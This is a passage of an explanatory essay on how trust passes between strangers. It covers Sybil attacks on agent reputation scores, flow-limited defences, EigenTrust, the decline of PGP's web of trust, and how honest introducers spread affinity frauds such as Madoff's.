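In a Sybil attack, an attacker uses many fake identities to manufacture agreement. Suppose Ben's agent makes one mistake and gives a weight of 0.9 to an agent that an attacker controls. The attacker creates 20 fake agents, vouches for each at full weight, and has each of them vouch for a dishonest bookkeeper at full weight. This creates 20 three-step paths from Ben's agent to the bookkeeper, each worth 0.5³ × 0.9, or about 0.11. NostrAgent's formula combines them into a score of 0.91.

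The attacker's own agent, which has only its direct link from Ben's agent, scores 0.45. Ben's agent would therefore trust the bookkeeper twice as much as the attacker's agent, even though its trust in the bookkeeper depends entirely on that agent's word. This happens because all 20 paths use the same first link, and the formula counts it 20 times. The middle column of figures below shows the scores when that link is counted once. The last column shows the maximum flow, which uses a different scale and is explained below.

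| Fake identities | NostrAgent's formula | Shared link counted once | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

A longer chain gives some protection. If Ana's agent made the mistake instead, and Ben's agent trusts Ana's at 0.9, each path has four steps and 20 fakes raise the score to only 0.65. But the attacker can raise it to 0.96 by creating 60 fakes.

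Larsen and Moghaddam's main reply is to make identities expensive. They assume each one costs at least 1,000 satoshis (a satoshi is the smallest unit of bitcoin). In their test, a ring of 20 fake identities reached a score of 0.998 for about 20,000 satoshis, while five identities reached 0.48 for 5,000. If a bitcoin is worth $100,000, those attacks cost $20 and $5. That cost might protect a service that sells weather data for pennies, but it would not deter anyone who hoped to get into Ben's bank account. The price also works only if somebody enforces it. Anyone can create a NostrAgent key for free, and the trust formula doesn't include payments, so Ben's agent would need a way to disregard attestations from identities that had never paid. Larsen and Moghaddam say the design deters fake identities but is not formally resistant to them.

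Larsen and Moghaddam also acknowledge that shared links always push the score up. For two two-step paths that share one link, they calculate that the excess is at most 1/16, or about 0.06. This is correct, since with every weight at 1 the formula gives 0.4375, while counting the shared link once gives 0.375. But two different two-step paths between the same two agents can't share a link, because each has a single agent in the middle, so the bound can apply only when the paths start from different trust roots. In the attack with 20 fakes, the excess is 0.46, more than seven times the bound. They leave the size of the error in realistic networks to future work.

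### Limiting the flow

A better defence treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the trust placed in the next agent. A stranger's score is the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from the recipient. In the attack on Ben's agent, the fakes are connected by many wide pipes, but any trust that reaches them must first pass through a single pipe with a capacity of 0.9. The original mistake still does damage, but the flow to the dishonest bookkeeper is at most 0.9, whether the attacker has one fake or 10,000.

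The trust that can reach an attacker's group is generally limited to the total capacity of the links from honest agents to that group. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example with two such links, each with a capacity of 10. Even if the attacker inflates the links among its fake agents to 1,000, the group can receive no more than 20 from honest agents.

This caps the score of each fake but not what a thousand fakes can collect in total. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can profit even if no fake scores higher than the attacker. If Ben's agent checks each bookkeeper separately, a thousand fake bookkeepers could each show it a flow of 0.9 through the same link and ask for an advance payment.

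One solution is to compute a single flow for everybody at once. Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Raph Levien founded in 1999, accepted members this way. Trust flowed from a few seed accounts, and every account had a capacity that shrank with its distance from them. An account used one unit of capacity to be accepted and could pass the rest to the people it certified. If an honest member with a capacity of five certified an attacker by mistake, at most four fake accounts could get in through that member, however many the attacker made.

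AgentValve, which decides whether an AI agent may pay a stranger, applies the same idea over time. It allows a payment only if paths from payer to payee have enough free capacity, which it then reserves. If the payer is satisfied, the capacity becomes free again. Otherwise it is permanently lost, so a link that has let through one fraud has less capacity for the next. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the honest agents' exposure stayed within the limit. However, a malicious buyer can destroy honest agents' capacity by complaining about good service. Zhang and colleagues limit this by making buyers first earn capacity through payments to honest sellers, and by restricting the length of paths.

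Flow limits also discard useful evidence. If Ana's agent knows ten careful, independent judges who all recommend the bookkeeper, their agreement reaches Ben's agent through the single link to Ana's, and it can't raise the score above that link's capacity. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, found a related problem when they rated online services from 66 million payments by AI agents. Their strictest method starts with the services a buyer already uses, finds the other customers of those services, and looks at where else those customers spend money. No new service can score more than the buyer has spent with services it knows. But many services can reach that limit, and the buyer then has no way to choose between them.

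Ramji and colleagues therefore loosened the limit so that agreement among customers counts for more. Their best-performing version ranked the service a buyer chose next in first place for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when they ranked services by number of customers. In simulation, an attacker had to spend 20% of the buyers' total spending to manipulate it, compared with 0.9% for a standard recommendation method that counts similar customers. The first two figures measure how well the ratings predict purchases, not whether buyers were happy with what they bought.

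A flow limit doesn't help when three honest introducers rely on the same testimonial. Each has a separate link from Ben's agent, so their combined flow is 2.7, the same as if they had judged independently.

### EigenTrust

The methods described so far give each recipient its own estimate of how far to trust a stranger. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina instead compute one score per participant for the whole network. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where malicious users offered corrupted files under false names.

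Each participant counts the good downloads it has received from each of the others and subtracts the bad ones. It replaces negative totals with zero, then divides each total by their sum so that its ratings add up to 1. If Ben's agent has totals of 6 for Ana's agent, 3 for Carlos's and −2 for a third, its ratings are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This stops an attacker from handing out unlimited trust, but it loses information. The third agent now gets the same rating as one that Ben's agent has never met, and totals of 600 and 300 would give the same ratings as 6 and 3.

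Next, each participant asks those it has rated for their own ratings and weights each answer by how much it trusts the participant who gave it. It then asks their contacts, and so on. After enough rounds, everyone arrives at the same list of scores, the principal eigenvector of the table of ratings. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, this took fewer than ten rounds.

Kamvar and colleagues assume that participants who provide good files will also rate others honestly. EigenTrust therefore treats functional trust as if it were referral trust. This is convenient for file sharing, but elsewhere it would mean trusting a good plumber to choose Ben's bookkeeper. The algorithm also needs a few pre-trusted participants, such as the network's founders. In every round, a fixed share of all trust, a, returns to them, so a group of attackers who rate only one another can't keep all the trust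 they receive. In simulations, EigenTrust reduced corrupted downloads even when such a group made up as much as 70% of the network.

An attacker can still benefit from creating fake identities. Suppose a is 0.1, nobody can rate themselves, and a small attacker receives an amount f of trust from honest participants in each round. Alone, the attacker scores 0.9f. If it creates one fake and the two rate only each other, trust circulates between them and the attacker's own score settles at about 4.7f. Stannat and colleagues describe the same attack on PageRank, the web-ranking method that EigenTrust resembles. Adding more fakes helps the attacker little, because the group's combined score can't exceed 9f. Richters and Peixoto object to EigenTrust partly because it counts such loops repeatedly, and partly because its scores are relative and the same for every observer.

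### The TrustChain draft

Iftode (2026), in *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol*, combines several of these ideas in an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the body that sets internet standards. Two agents that deal with each other both sign a record of it, and the records form a network. An agent's score is the product of three factors, each between 0 and 1:

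trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity

Connectivity measures the flow from trusted seed agents to the agent being scored. Integrity is the share of the agent's records that pass a check for tampering, and diversity is its number of distinct partners divided by five, capped at 1. An agent scores zero if no flow reaches it, so a group of fake agents with no link to the seeds would all score zero.

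As written, Iftode's formula has a flaw that prevents any agent except a seed from scoring more than one third. It divides the flow by everything the seeds send out, which gives a fraction no greater than 1, and then divides again by 3, apparently to require three independent paths. The diversity factor also rewards attackers for creating fake agents. An attacker with one genuine partner has a diversity of 0.2, but if it signs records with four of its own fakes, its diversity rises to 1 and its score increases fivefold.

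The records are also weaker evidence than a vouch, because they count how much two agents have dealt with each other, whatever the result. Even a seed's signed answer to a stranger's proposal creates a link along which trust can flow to the stranger. AgentValve is stricter, because accepting a stranger's payment does not increase an agent's trust in that stranger.

The draft also permits random walks in place of maximum flow, following *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022). A program starts 10,000 walks at the seeds, continues each with 85% probability at each step, and scores agents by how often the walks visit them. Iftode expects this to penalize honest agents with few connections less than maximum flow does, though it limits the gain from fake identities only gradually. Nasrulin and colleagues see a trade-off among resisting fake identities, doing without trusted parties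 and working for many purposes.

### Can any score resist fake identities?

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score can prevent an attacker from gaining trust by creating fake agents. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on who the agents are. An attacker can copy the entire honest network, with a fake for every agent and a fake rating for every rating. The copy of the most trusted agent then has the same position as the original, so a symmetric score must be the same for both.

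Some asymmetric scores escape this result because they measure trust from a chosen starting point that the attacker can't copy. That is why NostrAgent, EigenTrust and TrustChain all need roots, pre-trusted participants or seeds. Iftode's draft states that it offers no protection if nobody configures the seeds. But a starting point isn't enough on its own, since NostrAgent has one and 20 fakes still raised the bookkeeper's score far above that of the attacker behind it.

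In another well-known result, Seuken and Parkes argued that under three reasonable conditions, an attacker could always get work from others without doing any itself. Stannat and colleagues found that this no longer holds once the attacker's costs and profits are properly defined, and report that Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues require only that the attacker's gain stay in proportion to what it contributes, which is a looser standard than complete immunity.

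*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that many defences against manipulation assume a well-connected honest community with few links to the attackers, and that attacks at the edges of the network can defeat them. An honest newcomer with only one contact looks much like a fake one, so a strict rule shuts out both.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard under which AI agents can register on a blockchain and leave feedback about one another, shows what can happen when registries ignore these results. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) traced reviewers on three blockchains to the accounts that had first sent them money, and flagged between 59% and 91% of them as likely fakes. A shared source of funds is only circumstantial evidence, but the ratings had little evidence behind them either. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study,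 removing the flagged reviews left most rated agents on two of the three blockchains with no feedback. They also report that a single top rating, which cost a few cents or less to post, was enough to lift a typical agent above the study's threshold for trust.

The alternative is to check who is behind each identity. *Manipulation-resistant reputation* cites an early result by Douceur that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent fake ones under realistic conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a human principal, so a recipient can see when 20 endorsements come from one person and disregard the surplus. This would expose the attacker's 20 fakes, but it would not show that three honest introducers had all believed the same testimonial, because they are separate people.

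## Why did PGP's web of trust fail to connect strangers?

Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. Since the 1990s, its users have tried to establish who is behind an identity without a central authority. Zimmermann and Callas, in *The Evolution of PGP's Web of Trust*, describe the problem PGP had to solve as connecting people who have never met and so have had no chance to exchange keys. In the web of trust, users vouch for the keys of people they know, and others can rely on those vouches. The method still works in a few communities, but most users could never rely on it to confirm a stranger's key.

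Each PGP user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The private key also produces digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. None of this shows who owns a given key. If Ben searches a public server for the bookkeeper's key and finds one that an impostor uploaded under the bookkeeper's name, he will encrypt his bank statements for the impostor.

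### What a key signature means

Someone who signs a PGP key vouches only that, as far as they know, the key belongs to the name attached to it. In Abdul-Rahman's *The PGP Trust Model*, a researcher named Carol needs data from Bob, whom she has never met, and confirms his key through her colleague Alice's signature. She still asks Bob for a sample before she subscribes, because a valid key doesn't show that he is an honest or competent supplier.

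Alice's signature on Bob's key also doesn't show whether Bob is careful when he signs other people's keys. PGP therefore keeps two records about each key. Validity is the program's confidence that the key belongs to the named person, which it calculates from signatures. Introducer trust is a narrow form of referral trust, the user's own opinion of how well the key's owner checks other people's keys, and the user has to enter it by hand.

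Abdul-Rahman explains that PGP stores introducer trust only on the user's computer, to keep people's opinions of one another private. As a result, if Ana discovers that Carlos signs anything put in front of him, her software doesn't pass that information to Ben's.

### One full signature or three marginal ones

Under PGP's classic rule, a key is valid if one fully trusted introducer or three marginally trusted ones have signed it. The manual of GnuPG, a free program that follows the same standard, still lists these numbers as defaults, along with a maximum chain of five steps. The software counts a signature only if the signer's key is valid and the user has rated the signer as an introducer.

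Suppose Ben holds valid keys for four friends. He fully trusts Ana as an introducer and marginally trusts Carlos, Dina and Emil. The table shows how his software would treat the bookkeeper's key.

| Who has signed the bookkeeper's key | Result for Ben |
|---|---|
| Carlos and Dina | Marginally valid |
| Carlos, Dina and Emil | Valid |
| Ana alone | Valid |
| 500 people whom Ben has never rated | Unverified |

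The last row shows PGP's main strength. Twenty fake identities could inflate a score in NostrAgent, but in PGP even 500 have no effect unless Ben rates them by hand. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) considers such an attack unlikely for this reason. The drawback is that signatures from 500 honest strangers have no effect for Ben either.

The rule of three also gives the same result whether the introducers checked separately or all relied on the same document, although shared evidence should count only once. Abdul-Rahman adds that PGP counts all marginal introducers equally, although one may be twice as trustworthy as another.

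Now suppose the bookkeeper signs the key of her assistant, Farah. Ben's software knows that the bookkeeper's key is genuine but has no rating for her as an introducer, so it ignores her signature on Farah's key. To use a five-step chain, Ben would have to know and rate every introducer in it. Abdul-Rahman concludes that PGP has no real chains of introducers, because it cannot pass on trust in an introducer.

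### Trust signatures and meta-introducers

Version 5 of PGP added trust signatures, which vouch for a person's key and also for that person as an introducer. According to a Linux Foundation guide, a level-1 signature makes the key's owner a "trusted introducer", whose ordinary signatures count, and a level-2 signature makes the owner a "meta-introducer", who can also appoint trusted introducers.

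If Ben gives Ana's key a level-2 signature and Ana gives the bookkeeper's key a level-1 signature, Farah's key becomes valid for Ben, even though he has never rated the bookkeeper. The chain stops there because nobody has made Farah an introducer. A signer can also set an amount of trust from 0 to 120 and restrict it to certain addresses, according to *Web of Trust*, part of the documentation for Sequoia PGP, another program of this kind. Ben could therefore trust a company to vouch only for its own staff.

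Christianson's objection applies again to trust signatures, since they let Ana add introducers to Ben's list without asking him. The Linux Foundation guide warns that an attacker who steals the key at the top of such a structure can infiltrate the whole organisation. Users can avoid this risk by never making trust signatures, but then they have to rate every introducer themselves.

### How far the web reached

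The cryptographer Hal Finney pointed out in *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions* that a signature on a stranger's key is useful only if you know the signer, personally or by reputation. He could therefore reach the people he knew and the people they knew, but no one further away. People had assumed that six signatures would link any two strangers because they had heard that about six acquaintances do.

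He argued that a longer web would need a second kind of signature, to vouch for someone's care in signing keys. People could give these signatures only to close friends, not to a stranger after a glance at a driving licence. Without such signatures, he expected people to collect "huge laundry lists of signatures" in the hope that a correspondent would recognise one of the names.

Kinney (1995), in *the problem that destroyed PGP*, reported much the same from a user's point of view. In the latest collection of keys from a server at MIT, he found that most had no signature or only the owner's, and most of the rest were signed by people with no link to him. He saw "disconnected 'islands' of signatures" rather than a web, and could verify only keys from his immediate circle. This was one man's impression of one collection, but later measurements support it.

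Ulrich and colleagues analysed a copy of the public key servers from December 2009. It contained about 2.7 million keys, of which only 325,410 were usable and had given or received a valid signature. Within this web, the largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other had 44,952 keys, which was 14% of the web and less than 2% of all the keys on the servers. Most keys outside this core could verify very few others.

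Even in the core, the shortest chain between two keys averaged 6.07 steps, more than GnuPG's limit of five. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that about 40,000 of the core's keys were reachable within the limit, but their detailed results show that this was true only of the best-placed key. Three quarters of the keys could reach at most 30,500 others, about two thirds of the core, in five steps, and at most 3,300 in three.

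These figures are upper limits, because the servers record who signed a key but not whom each user trusts as an introducer. Most keys in the core also had only one or two incoming signatures. Three marginal introducers could not validate such a key, so anyone verifying it had to trust one of its signers fully.

Ulrich and colleagues did find signs that the web reflected real social ties. Two keys that shared a neighbour were directly linked almost half the time, and many clusters of keys came largely from a single country. They conclude that the web probably works well over short distances, especially for people who sign often. This helps friends and colleagues, but they need the web less than strangers do.

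### Cheap signatures with unclear meanings

The standard way to enlarge the web was the key-signing party, where people checked one another's identity documents and later signed the matching keys. *What defines an identity?* (Gunnar Wolf, 2014) describes one at the 2005 conference of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux operating system. More than 200 people stood face to face in a long ring, holding their passports, and moved along after each check. Wolf writes that by the end of two hours "nobody was checking anything anymore", and each person relied on somebody else to raise the alarm.

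A year later Martin Krafft tested the system at Debian's conference in Mexico. Halfway through the keysigning party, he started showing an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a state. Krafft (2006) reports that the owners of up to 120 keys saw the card, and only about 10% noticed and asked about it. He reported similar results from two earlier parties. Days after the party, no one had withdrawn a signature from his key.

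The test was informal, and it is weaker evidence than the 10% suggests. One participant told Krafft that he silently noted which keys he would not sign, so others may also have spotted the card and said nothing. Some, including Wolf, had known Krafft for years and didn't need a document to identify him. The card also showed his real name. The test therefore shows that people checked documents badly, but not that an impostor would have collected as many signatures.

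It also started an argument about what a signature should mean. The Debian developer Manoj Srivastava considered using the unofficial card an act of bad faith that tainted any signature based on it. Krafft replied that a signature should show that the signer is familiar with a person, and that the name on a birth certificate was of little use to Debian. Wolf goes further and will sign the key of someone he knows well under a pseudonym, but won't sign a stranger's key because they have a passport.

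A recipient who sees only the signature can't tell which of these policies the signer followed. The standard included several types of signature for different degrees of checking, but a draft revision, *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar* (2026), would require software to disregard the type that means the signer checked nothing and treat all the others alike.

Signing also took little effort and brought some prestige. Halasa (2011), in *kernel.org status*, quotes the Linux developer Jon Masters, who gave up key-signing parties because he found them "mostly a show" that let people boast of belonging to the well-connected core. Careless signers faced no penalty. Under the odds rule, someone who signs every key on the list has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the parties encouraged people to do that.

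### Look-alike keys and the effort of checking

A key is too long to compare by eye, so PGP users identify one by its fingerprint, a code of 40 letters and digits. Many used only the last eight characters, called the short ID. *Evil 32* (Klafter and Swanson, 2014) showed that an ordinary graphics processor could produce a key with any chosen short ID in four seconds. To persuade people to stop relying on short IDs, Klafter and Swanson made a fake key with a matching short ID for every key in the well-connected core. Somebody else then uploaded all the fakes to the public key servers.

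*Fake Linus Torvalds' Key Found in the Wild, No More Short-IDs* (2016), a message to the Linux kernel mailing list from a sender identified only by a number, warned that fake keys were circulating for Linux creator Linus Torvalds and other developers. Torvalds' real and fake keys both ended in 00411886. Some developers found that the fake keys in their names were signed by other fake keys, whose short IDs matched those of their friends' real keys. Vice's *Wave of Spoofed Encryption Keys Shows Weakness in PGP* traced many of the fakes to the 2014 research.

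This is close to the attack in Cheng and Friedman's proof, in which someone copies an entire honest network. In principle, the web of trust handles it well. If Ben starts from his own key and follows signatures from people he trusts, he will never reach the copy, because none of them has signed a key in it. But if he instead looks at the signatures on the server and sees familiar names and IDs, the copy looks as genuine as the original.

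Most people did not follow the signatures. Klafter and Swanson call the web a great mechanism but say it is so complicated that people often don't use it. GnuPG's manual says that signing keys and rating introducers takes a lot of time, and that even security-conscious users rarely do it thoroughly. The manual calls this anecdotal, but the small core that Ulrich and colleagues measured is consistent with it.

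Instead, users tend to accept the first key they see for an address and become suspicious only if it changes. This method is called trust on first use, and GnuPG offers an experimental version of it. The GnuPG manual warns that it gives much weaker protection than the web of trust, because it can show that Ben is still writing to the same key but not that the key belonged to the bookkeeper in the first place.

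### Signatures that nobody could remove

In the early 1990s, the designers of PGP's key servers feared that governments would force operators to replace keys. Robert J. Hansen, who was part of those discussions, recalls that they decided the servers would add information but never delete it. The servers compared their records regularly, so if one operator altered a key, the others would restore it. Anyone could add a signature to anyone's key, and the standard didn't limit how many signatures a key could have.

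In June 2019, unknown attackers used these rules against Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, another prominent contributor to PGP software. Hansen's key ended up with almost 150,000 signatures. Gillmor reports in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that his own key received about 55,000, which took up 17 megabytes. The signatures fooled nobody, but they made GnuPG almost unusable for anyone who downloaded the keys. Checking one of Gillmor's signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

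GnuPG responded on 9 July with a release that, by default, ignored every signature received from a key server except those that owners had made on their own keys (Koch, 2019, *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*). Koch, GnuPG's lead developer, acknowledged in his notes on the change that it made the servers unusable for obtaining keys for the web of trust. *Commit in gnupg/trunk* (Bisson, 2019) reproduces those notes and records that Arch Linux, another version of the operating system, reversed the change two days later because it broke Arch's own web of trust.

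Kinney had described the islands 24 years before the flood, so the flood did not cause the web's failure. But it cut off the main public supply of signatures. Hansen and Gillmor recommended a newer server, keys.openpgp.org, which distributed no third-party signatures.

The same design made it hard to take back a vouch. Hansen explains that when a signer revokes a signature, the original stays on the key and the server adds a notice to disregard it. A recipient who never downloads the key again won't see that notice. Revocation also depends on the signer noticing the mistake and acting on it, and in Krafft's case nobody had. A user who loses faith in an introducer can lower that person's rating, but the change affects only the user's own software.

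Publishing signatures, even accurate ones, also reduced privacy. A comment on LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019) quotes an earlier article's objection that the web of trust publishes a map of people's relationships, because each signature implies that two people met on a known date. This could endanger an activist or a journalist's source. Keeping signatures private would protect them, but strangers would then have no chain of signatures to follow.

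### Where the method still works

In a security discussion in December 2025, one participant asked whether anything used the web of trust, and another suggested Debian's collection of developers' keys. Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel. Both projects let many volunteers change software that millions of computers run, so they need to know which member made each change.

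Debian needs a signature to vouch only for identity. Krafft explains that the project mainly needs to know that the person who uploads a program is the same person who passed its admission process. Debian judges whether someone is fit to join during that process, so nobody has to treat a signature as a vouch for character.

The members also meet, work together for years and share an interest in keeping impostors out. After Krafft's test, Debian eventually replaced the long ring with a method that no longer required everyone to sign everyone else's key and left more time for people to talk and get to know one another. Debian still holds key signing parties, as the participant list for its *DebConf 25 Key Signing Party* shows.

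The kernel developers built their web after intruders broke into the project's main servers in 2011. In *kernel.org status*, Anvin (2011) asked developers to create new keys and have colleagues sign them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, the administrators have since assumed that any server could be compromised, so they trust developers instead. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* (2026) reports that a newcomer needs signatures from two existing kernel developers, and that one administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, maintains all the keys by hand.

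His work removes several of the problems that made the public web fail. Outsiders can't add thousands of signatures to the project's collection, members know where to find the right keys, and chains are short because the group is small. But the project's web works where somebody has already decided who belongs. It helps a kernel developer recognise a colleague she has never met, but a stranger with no contacts in the project still has to find two members willing to sign their key.

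### Certificate authorities

Web browsers identify sites through certificate authorities, which check who controls a website and sign its key. Each browser comes with a list of authorities to trust. According to the Sequoia documentation, institutions such as browser makers choose these authorities, whereas PGP users choose their own introducers. The website's operator obtains the certificate, so visitors don't have to do the work that so few PGP users were willing to do.

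Authorities can also delegate badly. Symantec, once one of the largest, let partner companies carry out checks and failed to supervise them properly. After Google raised the problem in 2017, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's existing certificates in stages. They had acted faster in 2011, after an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company soon went bankrupt.

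DigiNotar's false certificates could deceive users who had never heard of the company, while a careless PGP signer can mislead only those who rely on that signer. But a few browser makers could remove DigiNotar for almost everyone with a software update. No one can do that to a bad introducer in PGP's web, because every user would have to learn of the problem and change a private setting.

PGP has always allowed authorities, and some operated inside its web. Ulrich and colleagues recommend that newcomers get a signature from one because it immediately links them to the core. The German publisher Heise had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them were in the core. Heise's signature let others verify a newcomer's key, but to join the core the newcomer also had to sign other people's keys, and most did not.

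### PGP in 2025 and 2026

The web of trust survives in the software. The current standard, *OpenPGP* (Wouters and colleagues, 2024), retains trust signatures, and new installations of GnuPG still use the web of trust by default. But GnuPG still ignores third-party signatures from ordinary key servers. When it needs a key for an email address, it looks first on the user's own computer and then in a directory on the web server of the address's domain. If Ben finds the bookkeeper's key this way, he relies on whoever runs her email domain and needs no mutual acquaintance.

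The kernel's web may soon change as well. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) call it "neither scalable nor private" and propose a replacement that they are helping to build. In the design that LF Decentralized Trust describes, two people exchange signed credentials that record their relationship, and a community issues a credential to each member. Cryptographic proofs would let members show that they are real, distinct people without revealing who they are. Each person's software agent, which could be an AI agent, would issue and accept credentials for them. The developers aimed to have a version ready for kernel maintainers to review in October 2026.

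This would address the public map of relationships and much of the manual work, but it might worsen the problem of people giving signatures too easily. When the developers tried an app for exchanging relationship credentials at a one-day event in 2026, the 200 attendees formed more than 650 new connections with one another. A credential from a brief first meeting may be no better than a Debian signature based on a passport check.

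It also wouldn't settle whether a contributor is honest. The Linux Foundation asked for a new system after an attacker with an invented identity spent two years becoming a maintainer of XZ, a widely used Linux utility, and came close to spreading malicious code through it. Requiring contributors to prove they are real people known to other developers would have made that harder. But LF Decentralized Trust thinks a state was probably behind the attack, and a state could send a real employee to meet the other developers.

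## How do fraudsters exploit honest introducers?

The attacker in the XZ case used an invented identity, but many fraudsters rely on real people who sincerely recommend them. They do this in affinity fraud, which is investment fraud that targets an identifiable group, such as a congregation or an ethnic community. The US investment regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says in *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023) that the fraudsters often belong to the group or pretend to, and that they often enlist its respected leaders.

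### How a fraud spreads through a group

Suppose a fraudster joins a congregation and offers its treasurer an investment that pays 10% a year. The treasurer puts in some savings, and the first payments arrive on time. The investment is a Ponzi scheme, in which the fraudster pays earlier investors with newer investors' money. The treasurer doesn't know this and recommends the investment to friends, who invest without checking because they trust the treasurer. They receive payments too and tell others. The SEC's *Affinity Fraud* page notes that the leaders who help to spread such schemes often turn out to be victims themselves.

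The SEC describes an older case in which fraudsters allegedly used a sales pitch full of biblical references to sell bank trading programmes that did not exist. Church members unwittingly spread the word, and 125 people lost $7.4 million. Religion seems to be a common link in such schemes. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) cites a study of 367 Ponzi schemes in which a shared religion was among the connections that the SEC mentioned most often.

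The treasurer is honest and speaks from first-hand experience, as Jøsang requires of an introducer, but the fraudster created that experience by making the first payments. An honest manager would have made them too, so by the odds rule they are hardly any evidence of honesty.

A long run of good years can be evidence of fraud. Suppose an honest manager would reach the promised return in 80% of years, while a fraudster pays it every year. The probability of five good years in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the honest manager and 100% for the fraudster. If the chance of fraud was 5% at the start, it is about 14% after those five years. The effect is weaker if many frauds collapse early, because fewer of them then last five years.

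The tenth person to join may hear from nine satisfied investors. Each was paid separately, so they seem like independent witnesses, but they would have been just as satisfied if the investment didn't exist. The newcomer would learn more by asking an independent party whether that party holds the assets. Each newcomer can easily assume that an earlier investor has already asked, much as people in Debian's key-signing line relied on somebody else to raise the alarm.

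Bad news also spreads more slowly than good news. The SEC warns that victims may not report a fraud because they don't want to embarrass themselves or the group, especially if one of its leaders is involved. A newcomer who asks around may therefore hear mostly from people who are still happy.

### Who vouched for Madoff?

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme for decades until he confessed in December 2008. Many of his victims were Jewish people and charities, and Gurun and colleagues treat the scheme as an affinity fraud. They cite later estimates that put the losses between $10 billion and $17 billion.

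Irving Picard is the trustee winding up Madoff's firm and suing to recover money for the victims. In his *Trustee's Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), he writes that Madoff did not market his investment business and always relied on others to bring in money. Much of it came through feeder funds, which collect money from investors and place it with another manager.

Fairfield Greenwich, a firm in Connecticut, ran the largest. Its founders opened an account with Madoff in 1989 after a single meeting and put in $1.5 million as a test. According to CNNMoney's *Investment firm charged in Madoff case* (2009), the firm's Sentry fund eventually had more than 95% of its $7.2 billion with him. In *Initial Expert Report of Amy B. Hirsch*, Hirsch (2026) calculated for the trustee that Fairfield received over $800 million in fees from that fund between 2002 and 2008.

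Fairfield told investors that it checked Madoff's work and could point to several respected names. The table shows what each apparent check relied on. The last row comes from *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), in which the SEC's inspector general described how the agency missed the fraud. The other rows give the trustee's account, which Fairfield disputes.

| Apparent check | What it relied on |
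|---|---|
| Gil Berman, a former options trader, reviewed the trading every month | Monthly statements from Madoff's firm |
| Citco, a financial services company, was the fund's custodian | Madoff's firm held the assets, and Citco copied its records |
| PwC, a large accounting firm, audited the fund | Fairfield gave PwC false information and kept it from doing a complete audit |
| Friehling & Horowitz audited Madoff's firm | This was a two-person practice that was not qualified for the work |
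| The SEC examined Madoff several times | Examiners accepted his answers and never confirmed his trades with an independent party |

Most of these five opinions ultimately relied on Madoff's own records or answers, though an investor might have counted them as independent. Fairfield also overstated Berman's work. In 2003 it told a bank that he would "independently review and verify all portfolio activity". Berman testified that he did nothing to check the prices, and that Fairfield had told him to report the activity without comment.

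Fairfield says that Madoff deceived it too. According to InvestmentNews' *Firm rejects Madoff charges by Massachusetts regulator*, the firm pointed to clean audits, daily trade confirmations and checks on prices and assets. In an investors' lawsuit, *Pacific West Health Medical Center Inc. Employees Retirement Trust v. Fairfield Greenwich Group*, its lawyers argued that its principals had invested their own money with Madoff. That is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that they had checked anything. Massachusetts had accused Fairfield of a "profound disparity" between the checks it promised and those it made. InvestmentNews' *Fairfield Greenwich to pay $8M to clients burned by Madoff scam* reports that the firm settled for $8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the state dropped its fraud charges. The trustee argues that Fairfield knew Madoff wasn't trading, a claim the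 two sides were still litigating in bankruptcy court in January 2026.

International Business Times' *Fund operator Merkin charged with civil fraud in Madoff scheme* reports New York's allegation that another manager, J. Ezra Merkin, sent Madoff $2.4 billion of his clients' money without their permission. According to Time, the state put his fees at more than $470 million. It accused him of ignoring warning signs but not of knowing about the fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff middleman J. Ezra Merkin to pay $410 million in settlement* (2012) reports that he agreed that year to pay $410 million. His clients' trust passed to a man they had not chosen, which is the danger Christianson saw in transitive trust.

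Whatever Fairfield and Merkin believed about Madoff, they had a financial reason not to look too closely. They earned fees on the money they placed with him, so a check that exposed him would have ended those fees.

The SEC had no such motive, but it became an introducer against its will. Kotz found that Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them about its past examinations. It was true that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud. Investors took this to mean that the SEC vouched for him, although it had never properly tested whether he was running a Ponzi scheme.

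### What could Madoff's introducers have noticed?

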